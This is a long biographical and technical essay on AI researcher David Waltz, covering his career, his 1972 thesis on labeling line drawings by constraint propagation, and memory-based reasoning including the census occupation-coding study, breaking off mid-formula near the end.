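# David Waltz (1943–2012): his career, his research and his views on intelligent machines

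## Waltz's career in the records and in colleagues' recollections

David L. Waltz (1943–2012) was an American computer scientist who worked on artificial intelligence (AI) for four decades, at universities, a supercomputer maker and a corporate research laboratory. He is known mainly for two pieces of work. In his 1972 doctoral thesis at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT), he showed how a program can recover solid shapes from a line drawing by constraint propagation, a general technique in which the program removes options that conflict with their neighbors and repeats this as each removal rules out others. In the 1980s, he and Craig Stanfill, a colleague at Thinking Machines Corporation, developed memory-based reasoning, in which a program decides a new case by finding the most similar stored cases and using their outcomes. Colleagues also remember him for starting and running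 research groups, and for trying to save one of them.

*David L. Waltz, in Memoriam* (Gabriel, Finin and Sun, 2012) gives the fullest chronology of Waltz's career. Richard Gabriel helped him start his first research group, and Tim Finin and Ron Sun were his doctoral students. They are good witnesses to where he worked and with whom, and their dates mostly match those in his official biography. They are less reliable on how much credit he deserves. They write that his thesis created the field of constraint propagation, but Waltz had already made nearly the same claim in *David Waltz's Homepage*, so they may only be repeating him. John Markoff went further in his New York Times obituary, reprinted in *In Memoriam* (Gianchandani, 2012), where he opened by crediting Waltz with the foundation of today's search engines. Peter Norvig, then Google's director of research, was more careful in the same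 article. He said he did not know whether Google's founders had read Waltz's papers, but thought the idea had reached them through other people.

### MIT and the question of who supervised the thesis

When Waltz was a graduate student, the MIT Artificial Intelligence Laboratory was one of a handful of places where people worked on AI full time, and most of that work was symbolic. A symbol is a discrete token, such as a word or a mark for an edge, that stands for something in the world. A symbolic program reasons by combining and replacing these tokens under explicit rules. Such programs commonly solved problems by heuristic search, which meant trying possible steps one after another, using rules of thumb (heuristics) to choose which to try first, and backing up when a line of steps failed. The number of possible sequences grows quickly, and ten choices at each of six steps already make a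 million. Waltz and Mark Dowson planned a program that would search through the possible readings of a drawing. Waltz (1972) recalled in *Generating Semantic Descriptions From Drawings of Scenes With Shadows* that when Dowson built one, even the simplest scenes took huge amounts of computer memory. Waltz's thesis grew out of his attempt to reduce the possibilities before the search began.

Patrick Winston, who had himself written programs to interpret scenes of simple blocks, supervised this work, though several accounts leave the impression that Waltz did it as a student of Marvin Minsky, the laboratory's co-founder. Markoff wrote that Minsky taught Waltz, and Buderi, in *Computer Science Legend David Waltz, MIT and Columbia Vet, Dies at 68*, wrote that he "studied under" Minsky. In his acknowledgments, Waltz thanked Winston for having "supervised, advised, and encouraged me in this project",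 and thanked Minsky as a reader, one of the people who assess a thesis. MIT's library record for *Generating semantic descriptions from drawing of scenes with shadows* (1972) lists Winston as the only advisor.

The obituaries' "taught by" is still a fair description of Minsky's influence on Waltz, and misleads only if taken to mean supervision. Waltz added that Minsky's ideas were "largely responsible for the existence of this type of work", which is a large debt to acknowledge to a thesis reader. Minsky also played a direct part in Waltz's career twelve years later.

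### Illinois, 1973–1984

In 1973 Waltz moved to the University of Illinois at Urbana-Champaign, and Gabriel went with him. They wanted to build a laboratory like the one they had left. According to Gabriel and colleagues, the two had little to build it with: a place in the university's Coordinated Science Laboratory, some friendly electrical engineers on the faculty, a PDP-10 (the model of computer Waltz had run his thesis program on), an unreliable link to the ARPANET, the forerunner of the internet, and a few "misfit" graduate students. Waltz taught the AI courses. He and Gabriel put together a good working system for Lisp, the programming language used in most AI research at the time, and wrote the proposal that led to PLANES, a program that answered questions typed in English. Their first attempts to set up a multidisciplinary degree in AI failed.

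The group that did form still drew on several disciplines. By the late 1970s these included linguistics and psychology as well as computer science and electrical engineering. Waltz chaired the 1978 conference on Theoretical Issues in Natural Language Processing, which he brought to Urbana. In 1979 he began a sabbatical year in the AI department of BBN, a research company in Massachusetts. He took two doctoral students with him, Brad Goodman and Jeff Gibbons, and both ended up working there.

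Eleven students completed doctorates under him at Illinois. One was Finin, who went on to a long career in information systems and language understanding. Jordan Pollack wrote several papers with Waltz while still a student, including "Massively Parallel Parsing", on a connectionist approach to language. In a connectionist program, many simple units, loosely modeled on nerve cells, influence one another until the network settles on an interpretation of a sentence, whereas a symbolic program applies rules in sequence. According to BrandeisNOW's *David L. Waltz, computer science pioneer, former Brandeis professor, dies at 68*, the two helped define this field in the early 1980s. Pollack chaired the computer science department at Brandeis when the university published that judgment, so it came from a source close to him, but the papers confirm the collaboration. Pollack remembered Waltz as ambitious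 in research and "never dismissive of people or their ideas".

Both the memorial and Markoff's obituary credit Waltz with helping to create the Beckman Institute, the large interdisciplinary research center at Illinois, but neither describes what he did. The institute opened in 1989, five years after he had left, so his part must have been in the early planning.

### Thinking Machines and Brandeis, 1984–1993

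In 1984 Minsky drew Waltz back to Massachusetts by asking him to join Thinking Machines, an MIT spinoff in Cambridge. According to Gabriel and colleagues, Waltz was tempted by the prospect of working somewhere like the early AI Laboratory again. The company built the Connection Machine, a computer with up to 65,536 small processors working at once. Waltz became director of Advanced Information Systems and led the company's work on data mining and text retrieval for nine years. His best-known collaboration there was with Stanfill, on memory-based reasoning. The method suited the hardware because a machine with thousands of processors can compare a new case with thousands of stored ones at the same time.

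He took a part-time tenured post at Brandeis University, in nearby Waltham, the same year. There he pressed biologists and computer scientists to work together on what people now call computational neuroscience, and championed the Volen National Center for Complex Systems, an interdisciplinary center to house such work. BrandeisNOW reports that he collaborated on the proposal for federal money for the center, which is more specific than the record of his contribution to the Beckman Institute. He also helped the computer science department and its doctoral program grow. Tim Hickey, a former chair of the department, called him a dedicated mentor to junior faculty.

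Six more students earned doctorates with him at Brandeis, for a total of seventeen. Sun, who finished in 1992, became a cognitive scientist and worked on hybrid systems that combine connectionist networks with symbolic rules. That combination owes something to both halves of Waltz's career, though Sun and his co-authors do not emphasize this. They stress that many of the Brandeis students went into cognitive science, linguistics and biologically inspired computing, a wider range of fields than one would expect from a computer science group.

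### The NEC Research Institute and the merger of 2002

In 1993 Waltz left Thinking Machines, exchanged his post at Brandeis for an adjunct professorship, and became vice president for computer science at the NEC Research Institute outside Princeton, New Jersey. NEC, the Japanese electronics company, had founded the institute in 1989 to do basic research, at a time when few corporations still paid for it. SIAM News' *NEC Research Institute* (1998) describes about 40 principal scientists and as many collaborating ones, divided between computer science and physics, who chose their own problems, had their own budgets and could publish everything. The president was William Gear, a former head of computer science at Illinois, whose years there overlapped with Waltz's. Gear justified the expense by arguing that basic research "protects the company from surprises". By his estimates, the institute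 received less than a tenth of one percent of NEC's revenue.

One product of this freedom was CiteSeer, a free index of scientific papers. The program collected papers from the web, extracted their references and showed each citation in the paragraph where it occurred. BrandeisNOW paraphrases Hickey as saying that CiteSeer came out of NEC under Waltz's leadership, which is accurate if "leadership" means management. SIAM News credits the work to Steve Lawrence and Lee Giles, two scientists in the division that Waltz ran, and mentions no technical contribution by Waltz. He was not yet president of the institute when they built it.

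He was president from 2000 until 2002, when NEC closed the institute in its original form. Lance Fortnow, a theorist of computational complexity who joined the institute in 1999, described this period in *What happened at NEC?* (2003), a post on the blog Computational Complexity. Fortnow recalled that NEC first changed the institute's mission to put producing technologies ahead of basic research. Managers encouraged some researchers to join "technology groups" and look for practical uses of their work, but they left the theorists alone and continued to support basic research. Then, on November 1, 2002, NEC merged the institute with a more applied laboratory in the same building to form NEC Laboratories America. The new mission did not mention basic research. Managers with engineering backgrounds replaced the scientists in charge, and many of the research scientists, especially physicists,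 lost their jobs.

Fortnow did not mention Waltz in that post. More than eight years later, the day after Waltz's death, he wrote in *David Waltz (1943-2012)* (Computational Complexity, 2012) that Waltz had "risked his career to protect basic research, particularly theory", and "would end up losing the presidency of NEC in this conflict".

*On the Move* (Fox, 2003), a local newspaper article, gives NEC's side. Robert Millstein, who took over as president of the merged laboratory, told Fox that NEC had decided to work on "things that would help NEC rather than just produce papers". Fox placed the decision in the context of a gloomy outlook for technology businesses. Only 110 employees remained in the building, more than 31,000 square feet of it was for rent, and the scientists had to keep to a short list of fields such as internet software, secure systems, networking and bioinformatics. Two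 details in the article complicate the story that Waltz lost the presidency in a fight. Kojiro Watanabe, the head of the applied laboratory, also gave up his administrative post, and both he and Waltz stayed on to do research. Millstein, who had met Waltz through Thinking Machines, first came to NEC because Waltz asked him to consult.

None of this contradicts Fortnow's main point. He was there, and nothing in NEC's account suggests that Waltz welcomed the change. But Fortnow was one of the theorists Waltz was protecting, and he is the only witness who connects the loss of the presidency to that defense. The head of the applied side also lost his position in the merger, so Waltz might have lost the presidency whatever he had said about basic research. Fortnow did not blame the company: "I do not fault NEC for the decisions that it made."

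### Columbia, from 2003

Markoff wrote in his obituary that Waltz left NEC to help create a new center at Columbia University, omitting the merger and the months Waltz spent back in research. The Center for Computational Learning Systems opened in 2003, and Waltz directed it until he died. It studied machine learning, the branch of AI in which programs improve from data, and he steered it toward large practical problems. Its best-known project, with the utility Con Edison, used records from New York's electric grid to predict failures. Other projects dealt with human language, computational biology, computer vision and the reliability of large systems. According to Gabriel and colleagues, the center grew to 30 researchers. That made it close in size to the computer science half of the NEC institute, though its work was more applied than the research he had defended there.

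In *David Waltz*, a short notice, the machine learning researcher John Langford (2012) names Waltz as a founder of both the center and the New York Machine Learning Symposium, and says that the two "sheltered and promoted" the field.

The center appears to have continued for about five years after Waltz's death, judging from the careers of people who worked there. Ansaf Salleb-Aouissi, a research scientist at the center from 2006, left in 2015 for a lectureship in the university's computer science department, according to a curriculum vitae from Columbia University (2024). Smaranda Muresan, who works on language processing, joined the center in 2013 and moved to Columbia's Data Science Institute in 2017. Muresan's mailing address at the institute, 475 Riverside Drive with mail code 7717, had been the center's. Columbia Engineering's *Data Science Institute Transitions to University-wide Research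 Center* also dates the institute's expansion from the engineering school to the whole university to mid-2017. The institute most likely took in what was left of the center at that time, but this is an inference based mainly on two careers and a mailing address.

### The AAAI presidency and honors

From 1997 to 1999, while at NEC, Waltz was president of the American Association for Artificial Intelligence (AAAI), the main scholarly society for the field in the United States. Membership had fallen from 15,000 during the commercial boom in expert systems (programs that encode specialists' rules) to a steady 5,500 or so, but the society still had a good deal of money. In his presidential address, published as *The Importance of Importance* (1999), Waltz mostly argued that AI had neglected the ability to tell what matters from what does not. At the end he discussed what the executive council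 had agreed to do with the money, which he did not want merely saved "for a rainy day".

The council planned to create new prizes for AI researchers. Waltz reasoned that nobody wins a Nobel Prize or a Turing Award, the highest honor in computing, without first winning smaller prizes, and that other computing societies were unlikely to honor people whom their own field had not. The council also planned prizes for high school students and undergraduates, and a larger budget for scholarships that let students attend the national conference. It would hire science writers to explain the field to the public and invite two teams from an international science fair.

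Other measures concerned the federal government. Waltz and several colleagues had recently visited the National Science Foundation, the main public funder of American computer science, and had heard "over and over again" that AI researchers did not volunteer enough for public service. He concluded that legislators and funders would go on misunderstanding the field until AI researchers took part in government decisions. The council therefore agreed to give awards to AI researchers who served in government positions and to continue the visits, next at agencies including the Department of Defense and the National Institutes of Health. Most of this was still a plan when Waltz announced it in the summer of 1998, so the address is better evidence of his priorities as president than of how much the society carried out.

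He did a good deal of such service himself. He had chaired SIGART, the AI interest group of the Association for Computing Machinery (ACM). He later sat on advisory boards for the Army Research Laboratory and the National Science Foundation. He also served on the council of the Computing Community Consortium, which helps computer scientists agree on long-range research goals, during the consortium's founding years, and advised the Cork Constraint Computation Centre in Ireland, a laboratory devoted to the line of research his thesis had helped open.

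AAAI elected him a fellow in 1990, and ACM did so in 1998. AAAI gave him its Distinguished Service Award in 2011. Friends and colleagues held a celebration of his life in the spring of 2012, and a symposium in his honor took place at Brandeis on September 23 of that year.

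## The 1972 thesis: recovering solid shapes from line drawings

Waltz's thesis dealt with a basic problem in computer vision. A drawing of blocks on a table fits many solid scenes, because lines on paper carry no direct information about depth. What looks like one cube might be several odd pieces that happen to line up from where the viewer stands. Yet people tend to immediately see a single scene, even when the objects are new to them. Waltz wanted rules that would let a program do the same from one reasonably good drawing with shadows, without stored descriptions of particular objects. He was careful not to claim that people use the same rules.

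### Guzman, Huffman and Clowes

Adolfo Guzman, one of Minsky's students, had written a program called SEE (1968) that worked out which faces in a drawing belonged to the same object. It used junctions, the points where two or more lines meet, to link pairs of faces. Each link counted as evidence that the two faces belonged together. At a "fork", where three lines meet with no angle above 180 degrees, the program linked each pair of the three surrounding faces. At an "arrow", where three lines meet with one angle above 180 degrees, it linked the two faces on either side of the middle line, or shaft.

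In *Lecture 7*, an MIT class on the history of the problem, Winston described how Guzman found his rule by trial and error. Guzman first joined two faces if they shared a single link, but this merged separate objects, and requiring two links left some faces unassigned to any object. He therefore kept the two-link requirement but applied it repeatedly, treating each group of joined faces as one face in the next round. Winston also repeated a story, without vouching for it, that at Guzman's thesis defense Minsky wanted to make him a professor while David Huffman, also on the committee, wanted to reject the thesis as ad hoc.

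Huffman, and independently Max Clowes in Britain, published a different approach in 1971. They labeled each line by what it represents in the scene. An edge can be convex, like the outer edges of a box, or concave, like the edge where a wall meets the floor. It can also be a boundary, where one face hides whatever lies behind it. A boundary is marked with an arrow that shows which side the nearer object is on, and the arrow can point either way, so there are four labels in all. Huffman also assumed that exactly three faces meet at every corner, and that a slight change of viewpoint would not alter the arrangement of the junctions.

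Under those assumptions, very few combinations of labels are physically possible. Three planes divide the space around a corner into eight parts, some solid and some empty, so one can list every possible corner, look at it from each empty part, and write down the resulting junction. Mackworth (1975), in *How to See a Simple World*, pointed out that four labels allow 16 combinations at an L, a junction of two lines, but only 6 can occur. At a fork, only 5 of 64 can. The complete catalog has 18 entries: 6 for the L, 5 for the fork, 3 for the arrow and 4 for the T, which appears where one object partly hides a line behind it. Winston's lecture and the code in Norvig (1991), *waltz.lisp*, give the same four counts.

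The catalog also explained why Guzman's program had worked. Mackworth showed that if every object is convex, a fork or an arrow has only one possible reading, and Guzman's links cross exactly the lines that must be convex edges. Guzman's rules worked for simple blocks but failed on concave objects, such as blocks with holes.

### A larger catalog

Huffman and Clowes had left out shadows and cracks (the flat seams between blocks whose faces lie flush). Waltz added both, which gave him five kinds of line. These needed seven labels, because boundaries and shadow edges each have two possible directions. Two lines meeting at an L could therefore be labeled in 7 × 7 = 49 ways, but only 9 of these can occur. For example, if one line of an L is the edge of a shadow, the other must be one too. A junction of three lines has 343 combinations.

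He then divided the labels more finely, partly following a suggestion by Eugene Freuder, who also worked on vision at the laboratory. A concave edge might lie within one object or mark the place where two or three objects touch, so Waltz gave these cases separate labels. He also recorded whether the surface on each side of a line was lit, in a shadow cast by something else, or turned away from the light. These distinctions constrain one another. For example, if one side of a crack is lit, the other side must be too. These divisions brought the number of line labels to 57, and separate labels for edges that border the table later raised it to 81.

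Waltz's catalog of junctions for scenes in which three planes meet at each corner had 505 entries. The program had to store some of them in several rotations, which brought the list to 717, and adding the lighting brought it to 3,256. That is still far fewer than the 185,193 possibilities that a single junction of three lines would have if the 57 labels could combine freely. Of the 505 entries, 268 allow only one pattern of lighting. The stored table took about 14,000 words of memory, compared with about 4,000 for the rest of the labeling program.

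Waltz at first expected the longer catalog to make the problem harder. He tried to collapse his labels into a smaller set, then gave up and typed them all in, hoping that the program's results would show him which ones he could merge. But the program worked because the labels were so detailed. Under the old scheme, two neighboring junctions matched whenever both allowed the line between them to be concave. Under the new one, they also had to match on which objects met there and how the light fell, which eliminated most accidental matches. He concluded that "one should not be afraid of semi-infinities", since a program may need a very long list of plain facts to capture what follows from a few general ideas.

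### The filtering procedure

Besides taking so much memory, Dowson's search program had ended up with many readings of each scene, most of which differed by only one or two line labels. Waltz still expected to need a search, and wrote a filter to run first. An option here means one catalog entry for a junction, which gives a label to every line that meets there. The procedure, now known as Waltz filtering, runs as follows:

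1. Take a junction and attach every option that the catalog lists for its type, leaving out those that local evidence excludes. If one region is brighter than the next, for instance, a shadow can only be on the darker side.
2. Compare the junction with each neighbor that already has a list. Delete any option that gives the connecting line a label that none of the neighbor's options gives it.
3. Make the same comparison in the other direction, deleting options at the neighbors that no longer have a match.
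4. Wherever a deletion occurs, check the junctions next to it, and continue outward until nothing changes. Then go on to the next junction.

The program never guesses, so it has nothing to undo. It always stops eventually, because each change permanently removes an option, and N junctions with at most M options each allow no more than M × N deletions. The order in which it processes the junctions affects the speed but not the result. Waltz had the program begin with the outline of the scene, where junctions typically have about a tenth as many options as those inside.

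A cube seen from above one corner shows how this works with the simpler Huffman–Clowes catalog. The three visible faces meet at a fork in the middle, and three arrows alternate with three L junctions around the outline. The catalog gives 5 options for the fork, 3 for each arrow and 6 for each L, which makes 5 × 3³ × 6³ = 29,160 combinations.

Suppose the cube hangs in space, so that every line of its outline is a boundary with the cube on the inner side. Each L then has one option left. So does each arrow, because the catalog has only one arrow with boundaries on both outer lines, and its shaft is convex. The three shafts are also the three lines of the fork. Of the fork's five options, one makes all its lines convex, one makes them all concave, and three combine a concave line with two boundaries. Only the first fits the convex shafts, so the filter labels all nine lines without a search.

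| Stage | Options at the fork | At each arrow | At each L | Combinations |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Catalog only | 5 | 3 | 6 | 29,160 |
| Filter, outline unmarked | 1 | 2 | 3 | 216 |
| Filter, outline marked as boundary | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |

The middle row shows the result when the outline is unmarked. The filter still shows that the three inner edges are convex, but it leaves 216 combinations, only four of which are consistent all the way round. In one the cube floats, in another it rests on a floor, and in the other two it sticks to a wall on the left or the right. A program has to search to separate these four. Norvig's code picks a junction that still has several options, tries each in turn, and filters again after every choice. *Waltz Filtering Process*, a short teaching outline, also ends with a search of the remaining options.

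### What happened when Waltz ran it

Waltz wrote that he was "amazed" when the filter alone found a single label for every line in the first few scenes he tried. In more complicated scenes a few lines usually remained ambiguous, and he could not resolve some of those himself. He never had to build the full search he had planned.

In the main results, the program labeled a series of scenes of plane-faced blocks with shadows. It either found a unique labeling or left unclear only how the light fell on one or two surfaces. Waltz specified which region was the background and which regions were brighter, though he reported that the program did nearly as well, but more slowly, without this information. The ambiguity about lighting was reasonable because the program used only the way lines connected, not their lengths or (except to sort junctions into types) their directions. Waltz could redraw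 a scene with the same connections so that the top of a block really did face away from the light.

He also reported that running time grew roughly in proportion to the number of lines, whereas the time to search through complete interpretations would grow exponentially. He attributed this to the T junctions that usually separate objects in a drawing. The crossbar of a T belongs to the object in front and the stem to whatever lies behind, so a deletion on one side seldom affects the other. Most chains of deletions therefore end within a single object and its shadow.

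This is good evidence that the method worked on the kind of scene Waltz had in mind, but weaker evidence of how often it worked. He chose the drawings, presented them as examples of success and did not give a success rate over a fixed collection. He did, however, discuss the failures unusually thoroughly, in a long section and most of another chapter.

### Where the program failed

Many of the program's failures came from information it did not use. Without shadows, it could not tell whether a block sat on the table, was stuck to a wall or rested on a smaller block out of sight. It did not account for gravity. In one scene it accepted two dark patches as shadows, although tracing the direction of the light would show that no hidden object could have cast them. In another, it returned a second reading of a hole, one that Waltz had not noticed. He argued that such readings were legitimate,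 and for several he drew a new scene, with the same or nearly the same connections, in which the strange reading looked natural. Using the directions of lines would have removed many of these readings. Waltz sketched how to do this but had not programmed it, and he thought it might take as much work as everything he had done so far.

Imperfect drawings were a more serious problem. The laboratory's line-finding program tended to miss short lines, and it treated lines that were only nearly aligned as straight continuations of each other. To compensate, Waltz added the most common faulty junctions to the catalog, such as a fork that looks like an L because one of its convex lines is missing. If more than a few lines were missing, his program usually reported that it could not label the scene.

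Accidental alignments, in which an edge in front happens to cross a corner behind it, could produce too many new junctions to list. The program handled these by altering the drawing as if the viewer had moved slightly, trying to label each new version, and accepting the first that worked. Waltz acknowledged that this version might be wrong. If the program labeled a faulty junction early, the contradiction would appear at a good junction later.

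All of this kept the method some way from real vision. Three years later, Mackworth observed that nobody had yet built it into a program that started from the gray levels of a photograph. He also noted that Waltz's program, like the Huffman–Clowes scheme, could label some objects that cannot exist. Neither scheme requires faces to be flat. The "impossible triangle" of Penrose and Penrose therefore passes the Huffman–Clowes test, since each of its corners is valid on its own.

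The filter can also leave options that belong to no complete labeling. An option survives if every neighbor has some option to match it, but those matches may conflict with one another further along. In an example Waltz gave, he applied the filter to a simple drawing using his original seven line labels, and at every junction it left options that no complete labeling contained. He wrote that with the large catalog, the filter left the same options as an exhaustive search would have in every case he tried, but he offered no proof that this would always happen.

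### Arc consistency and the worst case

Mackworth (1977), in *Consistency in Networks of Relations*, generalized the method from drawings to any problem with a set of variables, a list of possible values for each, and constraints on which values can go together. In Waltz's case the variables are the junctions, the values are their options, and the constraint is that a line must have the same label at both ends. If two variables *i* and *j* share a constraint, the arc from *i* to *j* is consistent when each value still listed for *i* has at least one value listed for *j* that the constraint allows with it. Deleting the values of *i* that have no such partner makes the arc consistent. A network is arc consistent when every arc is consistent in both directions.

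Mackworth gave three ways to achieve this. The simplest, AC-1, rechecks every arc after any change. AC-2 follows Waltz's procedure, adding one variable at a time and letting the deletions spread. AC-3 keeps a list of the arcs that a deletion might have affected and checks only those, in any order. Waltz's procedure is a special case of AC-3, apart from one small difference. Mackworth listed several uses, including number puzzles, room layout, cutting cloth and retrieving facts from a database.

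The general form also makes it easier to see that filtering can fail to detect when a problem has no solution. Suppose three regions of a map touch one another and only two colors are available. For any two regions, each color in one is compatible with the other color in its neighbor, so the network is arc consistent and the filter deletes nothing, yet the map cannot be colored. Mackworth defined a stronger condition, path consistency, which checks pairs of values against a third variable and would catch this case, but he noted that even quite restricted problems of this kind can take exponential time to solve completely. He also doubted that Waltz's proportional running times would carry over to subjects without something like the T junction, or even to drawings of single objects with more and more faces.

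Lefteris Kirousis and Christos Papadimitriou proved that deciding whether a line drawing has any consistent Huffman–Clowes labeling is NP-complete, one of a large class of problems for which no known method avoids exponential growth in the worst case. This is consistent with Waltz's results, which concern ordinary scenes. In his 1987 report *On Effectively Labeling Planar Projections of Polyhedra*, Kirousis offered a possible explanation for the difference. If at least one line of every fork is known to be convex or concave rather than a boundary, the time needed to decide whether a labeling exists grows only in proportion to the size of the drawing. The drawing often provides this information, because the shaft of an arrow can never be a boundary. In the cube, for example, all three lines of the fork are shafts.

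### Did the thesis create the field?

In their memorial, Gabriel and colleagues credit the thesis with creating the field of constraint propagation. Mackworth, who set out to trace the history as well as the algorithms, credits more people. He attributes the basic step, deleting a value that has no partner, to Richard Fikes, who published it in 1970 in a description of a general problem-solving program. Before that, Rod Burstall had written a program for puzzles in which letters stand for digits, which alternated between tightening constraints and splitting the lists of values. Mackworth found some early elements of the approach in a still earlier program by Stephen Unger (1964) for testing whether two networks have the same structure. Ugo Montanari's mathematical treatment of path consistency followed in 1974.

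Waltz's bibliography lists none of the three earlier works, so he probably arrived at the idea on his own. He credited Huffman and Clowes with the labels and Freuder with the suggestion for dividing them, and he said that Dowson's difficulties persuaded him to try a filter. The claim that he created the field is too strong if it means that nobody had propagated constraints before him. He added a procedure that let each deletion set off others across a whole network, and he showed, on a problem with thousands of catalog entries, that this could make most of the search unnecessary. Mackworth named Waltz and Montanari as the two main contributors to the ideas he was bringing together, which seems fairer than giving Waltz sole credit.

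## Systems tested on data and put to use, from Illinois to Columbia

Waltz chose the test drawings for his thesis program himself. Most of his later projects used material that nobody had cleaned up first, such as questions typed by people who knew no programming, census answers in the respondents' own words, and an electric utility's raw records.

### PLANES and the parsing model

PLANES answered English questions about a large database of aircraft flights and maintenance. In *The PLANES System*, Waltz, Finin and colleagues (1976) presented the program as a way to use such a database without learning a formal query language. To make this possible, it had to tolerate simple errors, accept many ways of phrasing a request, and ask the user when something was unclear.

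In *Writing a Natural Language Data Base System*, Waltz and Goodman described four steps for turning a user's request into a database query. The program first finds the parts of the request that refer to something in the database, such as an aircraft or a date. It then matches them against larger templates, called concept case frames, for the kinds of question a user might ask. If the template still has gaps, the program fills them from the earlier conversation or by asking the user. Finally, it turns the completed template into a formal query. For example, if a user asks how many flights a certain plane made in May and then types only "In June?", the program has to take everything but the date from the first request.

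This works because people can sensibly ask only a limited range of questions about an aircraft database. Waltz and Goodman suggested ways to build the same parts for other databases, but their examples came from PLANES. These examples explain the design well, but they are weak evidence of how often the program would satisfy a new user.

The connectionist parsing model that Waltz published with Pollack in 1985 handled ambiguity differently. Each unit stands for a possible reading of a word or phrase, and its activity rises and falls. Compatible readings excite one another, and competing readings inhibit one another. In "The bat flew out of the cave", for instance, "cave" would strengthen the animal reading of "bat", which would in turn weaken the reading as a wooden club. The model resembles Waltz filtering in that local compatibility determines the interpretation of the whole. But the filter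 deletes options permanently, whereas a reading in the network can start out weak and recover as other evidence builds up.

Waltz remained interested in connectionist models but did not expect them to learn all of language from experience. He thought any successful large system would need some structure built in from the start. By 1987 his research had moved to memory-based reasoning, which he saw as descended from older work on associative memory and informed by connectionism.

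### How memory-based reasoning works

Stanfill and Waltz introduced the method in their 1986 paper "Toward Memory-Based Reasoning". They proposed that a program keep its examples and reason from them directly, so that it would need neither hand-written rules nor a detailed theory of its subject. Most AI researchers assumed that expert knowledge took the form of rules, and that a program that learned from examples should derive rules from them.

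In his official biography, Waltz credited himself and Stanfill with originating the field of memory-based reasoning. That is fair if the field means their program of research, but the central idea was older. *Trading MIPS and Memory for Knowledge Engineering* (1992), which Waltz wrote with Creecy, Masand and Stephen Smith, describes memory-based reasoning as a series of variations on nearest-neighbor classification, which gives a new case the same category as the most similar known case. The paper cites work on that technique from 1967. Stanfill and Waltz added statistical methods for deciding which similarities matter, and ran the comparisons on the Connection Machine.

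The machine's processors all carried out the same operation, each on its own data, under the control of an ordinary computer. In the simplest arrangement, each processor holds one stored case. The controlling computer broadcasts the new case one feature at a time, and every processor whose case has that feature adds to its running score. The machine then finds the highest score. With a processor for each case, the search time stays nearly constant as cases are added.

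Counting shared features would be a poor measure of similarity, because some features reveal much more than others. Stanfill and Waltz therefore weighted each feature by how well it predicts the outcome. For a feature *f*, the program finds the proportion of stored cases with that feature that fall into each category, squares these proportions and adds them up:

weight(*f*) = Σ P(category | *f*)²

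A feature found in only one category has a weight of 1. A feature spread evenly over N categories has a weight of 1/N.

Suppose the memory holds four invented patients, and that a new patient has a fever, a headache and a rash. Fever and headache each occur in three of the stored patients, all with different diagnoses, so each of these two symptoms has a weight of (1/3)² + (1/3)² + (1/3)² = 1/3. Rash occurs only with chickenpox and has a weight of 1.

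| Invented patient | Symptoms | Diagnosis | Shared symptoms | Weighted score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | fever, headache, cough | flu | 2 | 0.67 |
| B | fever, headache, sore throat | strep throat | 2 | 0.67 |
| C | fever, headache, blocked nose | sinusitis | 2 | 0.67 |
| D | rash, itching | chickenpox | 1 | 1.00 |

Patient D is the worst match by a simple count but the best with the weights, so the program suggests chickenpox. Four patients are far too few to show that a rash always means chickenpox, which is why the method needs a large memory.

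One close match can also mislead, so many versions of the method add up the scores of several of the nearest cases by category and choose the category with the highest total. Creecy and Masand gave an example from census data on occupations in which two stored cases, "Apprentice Carpenter Painter" and "Apprentice Painter", tied for the best match. A program that used only the nearest case could wrongly choose the category for carpenters' apprentices. Seven of the 15 nearest cases belonged to the category for construction painters, and their scores totaled 261, compared with 45 for carpenters' apprentices.

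### Pronunciation and medicine

The first application was MBRtalk, a program that pronounced English words by comparing them with words whose pronunciation it had stored. English suits this approach because its spelling has many regularities and many exceptions. A reader who sees the made-up word "veat" can guess how to say it from "heat", "seat" and "veal". A rule based on those words would get "great" wrong, but a program that has stored "great" does not need the rule. The method depends heavily on the quality of its stored examples. In a 1987 follow-up, Stanfill tested how the algorithm behaved as he varied the number of examples, added distracting information and introduced errors into the data.

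Another experimental system, described in *The Prospects for Building Truly Intelligent Machines* (Waltz, 1988), diagnosed patients by finding earlier patients with the most similar symptoms and characteristics and proposing the same diagnoses. Waltz acknowledged that it made no use of patients' histories and could not work out that the dose of a medicine should depend on the patient's weight. He also cited research suggesting that people reason largely from stereotypes and variations on them, which the system did not do.

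The problem with doses comes from the method itself. Suppose the memory holds a 50-kilogram patient who received 250 milligrams of a drug and a 70-kilogram patient who received 350. For a 100-kilogram patient, a rule of 5 milligrams per kilogram gives 500 milligrams, but a program that copies the nearest case gives 350. More cases would narrow the gap, but the program would still not represent how dose relates to weight. Some researchers in case-based reasoning, a related approach that also works from past cases, made a broader objection along these lines. They accepted that memory-based reasoning had advantages but argued that a truly intelligent system also needs a model of its subject. Waltz's own example supports them, at least for tasks that require calculating a quantity rather than choosing a category.

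### The census study

The method was better suited to sorting people's descriptions of their jobs into categories. For the 1990 census, the US Census Bureau had to assign each of an estimated 22 million responses to one of 232 industries and one of 504 occupations. Doing it all by hand would have cost about $15 million. The bureau had spent eight years developing an expert system for this work, based largely on the phrases in its clerks' coding manuals.

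To test that system, the bureau had assembled 132,247 responses from the 1980 census. Clerks had coded each one three times, and experts had reviewed the results. Creecy, at the bureau, had already used these responses to build a statistical classifier. It performed worse than the expert system, but it convinced him that the data could support a better classifier on a more powerful computer. Masand and Smith, at Thinking Machines, joined him and Waltz in building one with memory-based reasoning. They called it PACE, for Parallel Automated Coding Expert, and ran it on a Connection Machine with 8,192 processors, each holding about 16 of the stored responses.

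Each response had three numerical fields and four free-text fields for the company's name, the industry, the occupation and the person's duties. The program treated a word as a different feature in each field, since "attorney" under occupation usually means a lawyer, while under industry it often means a clerk or secretary in a lawyer's office. The team also decided against reducing words to a common stem, which would have lost the distinction between "attorney" and "attorneys". Of the responses containing "attorneys", 98 percent belonged to the legal services industry, compared with 68 percent of those containing "attorney".

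Pairs of words could be even more informative. The word "shop" in the industry field gave a 24 percent chance that the response belonged to general machinery, and "machinist" in the occupation field gave 29 percent. Together they gave 93 percent. Such pairs brought the number of features to more than 4.5 million, and the Connection Machine could calculate all their weights in under ten minutes. Creecy's earlier classifier had run on a conventional computer that could not handle the pairs.

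The best scoring method differed between the two tasks. For occupations, the team used single words with the squared-proportion weights and let the 12 nearest cases vote. That kind of weight has a weakness, however. The word "weaver" belongs to the cloth-weaving category 84 percent of the time and to four others much more rarely, yet its single weight of 0.71 counts equally toward all five. For industries, the team therefore gave each feature a separate weight for each category, equal to the probability of that category given the feature, and combined the weights *w* of the matching features as follows:

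score = 1 − (1 − *w*₁)(1 − *w*₂)(1 − *w*₃)…

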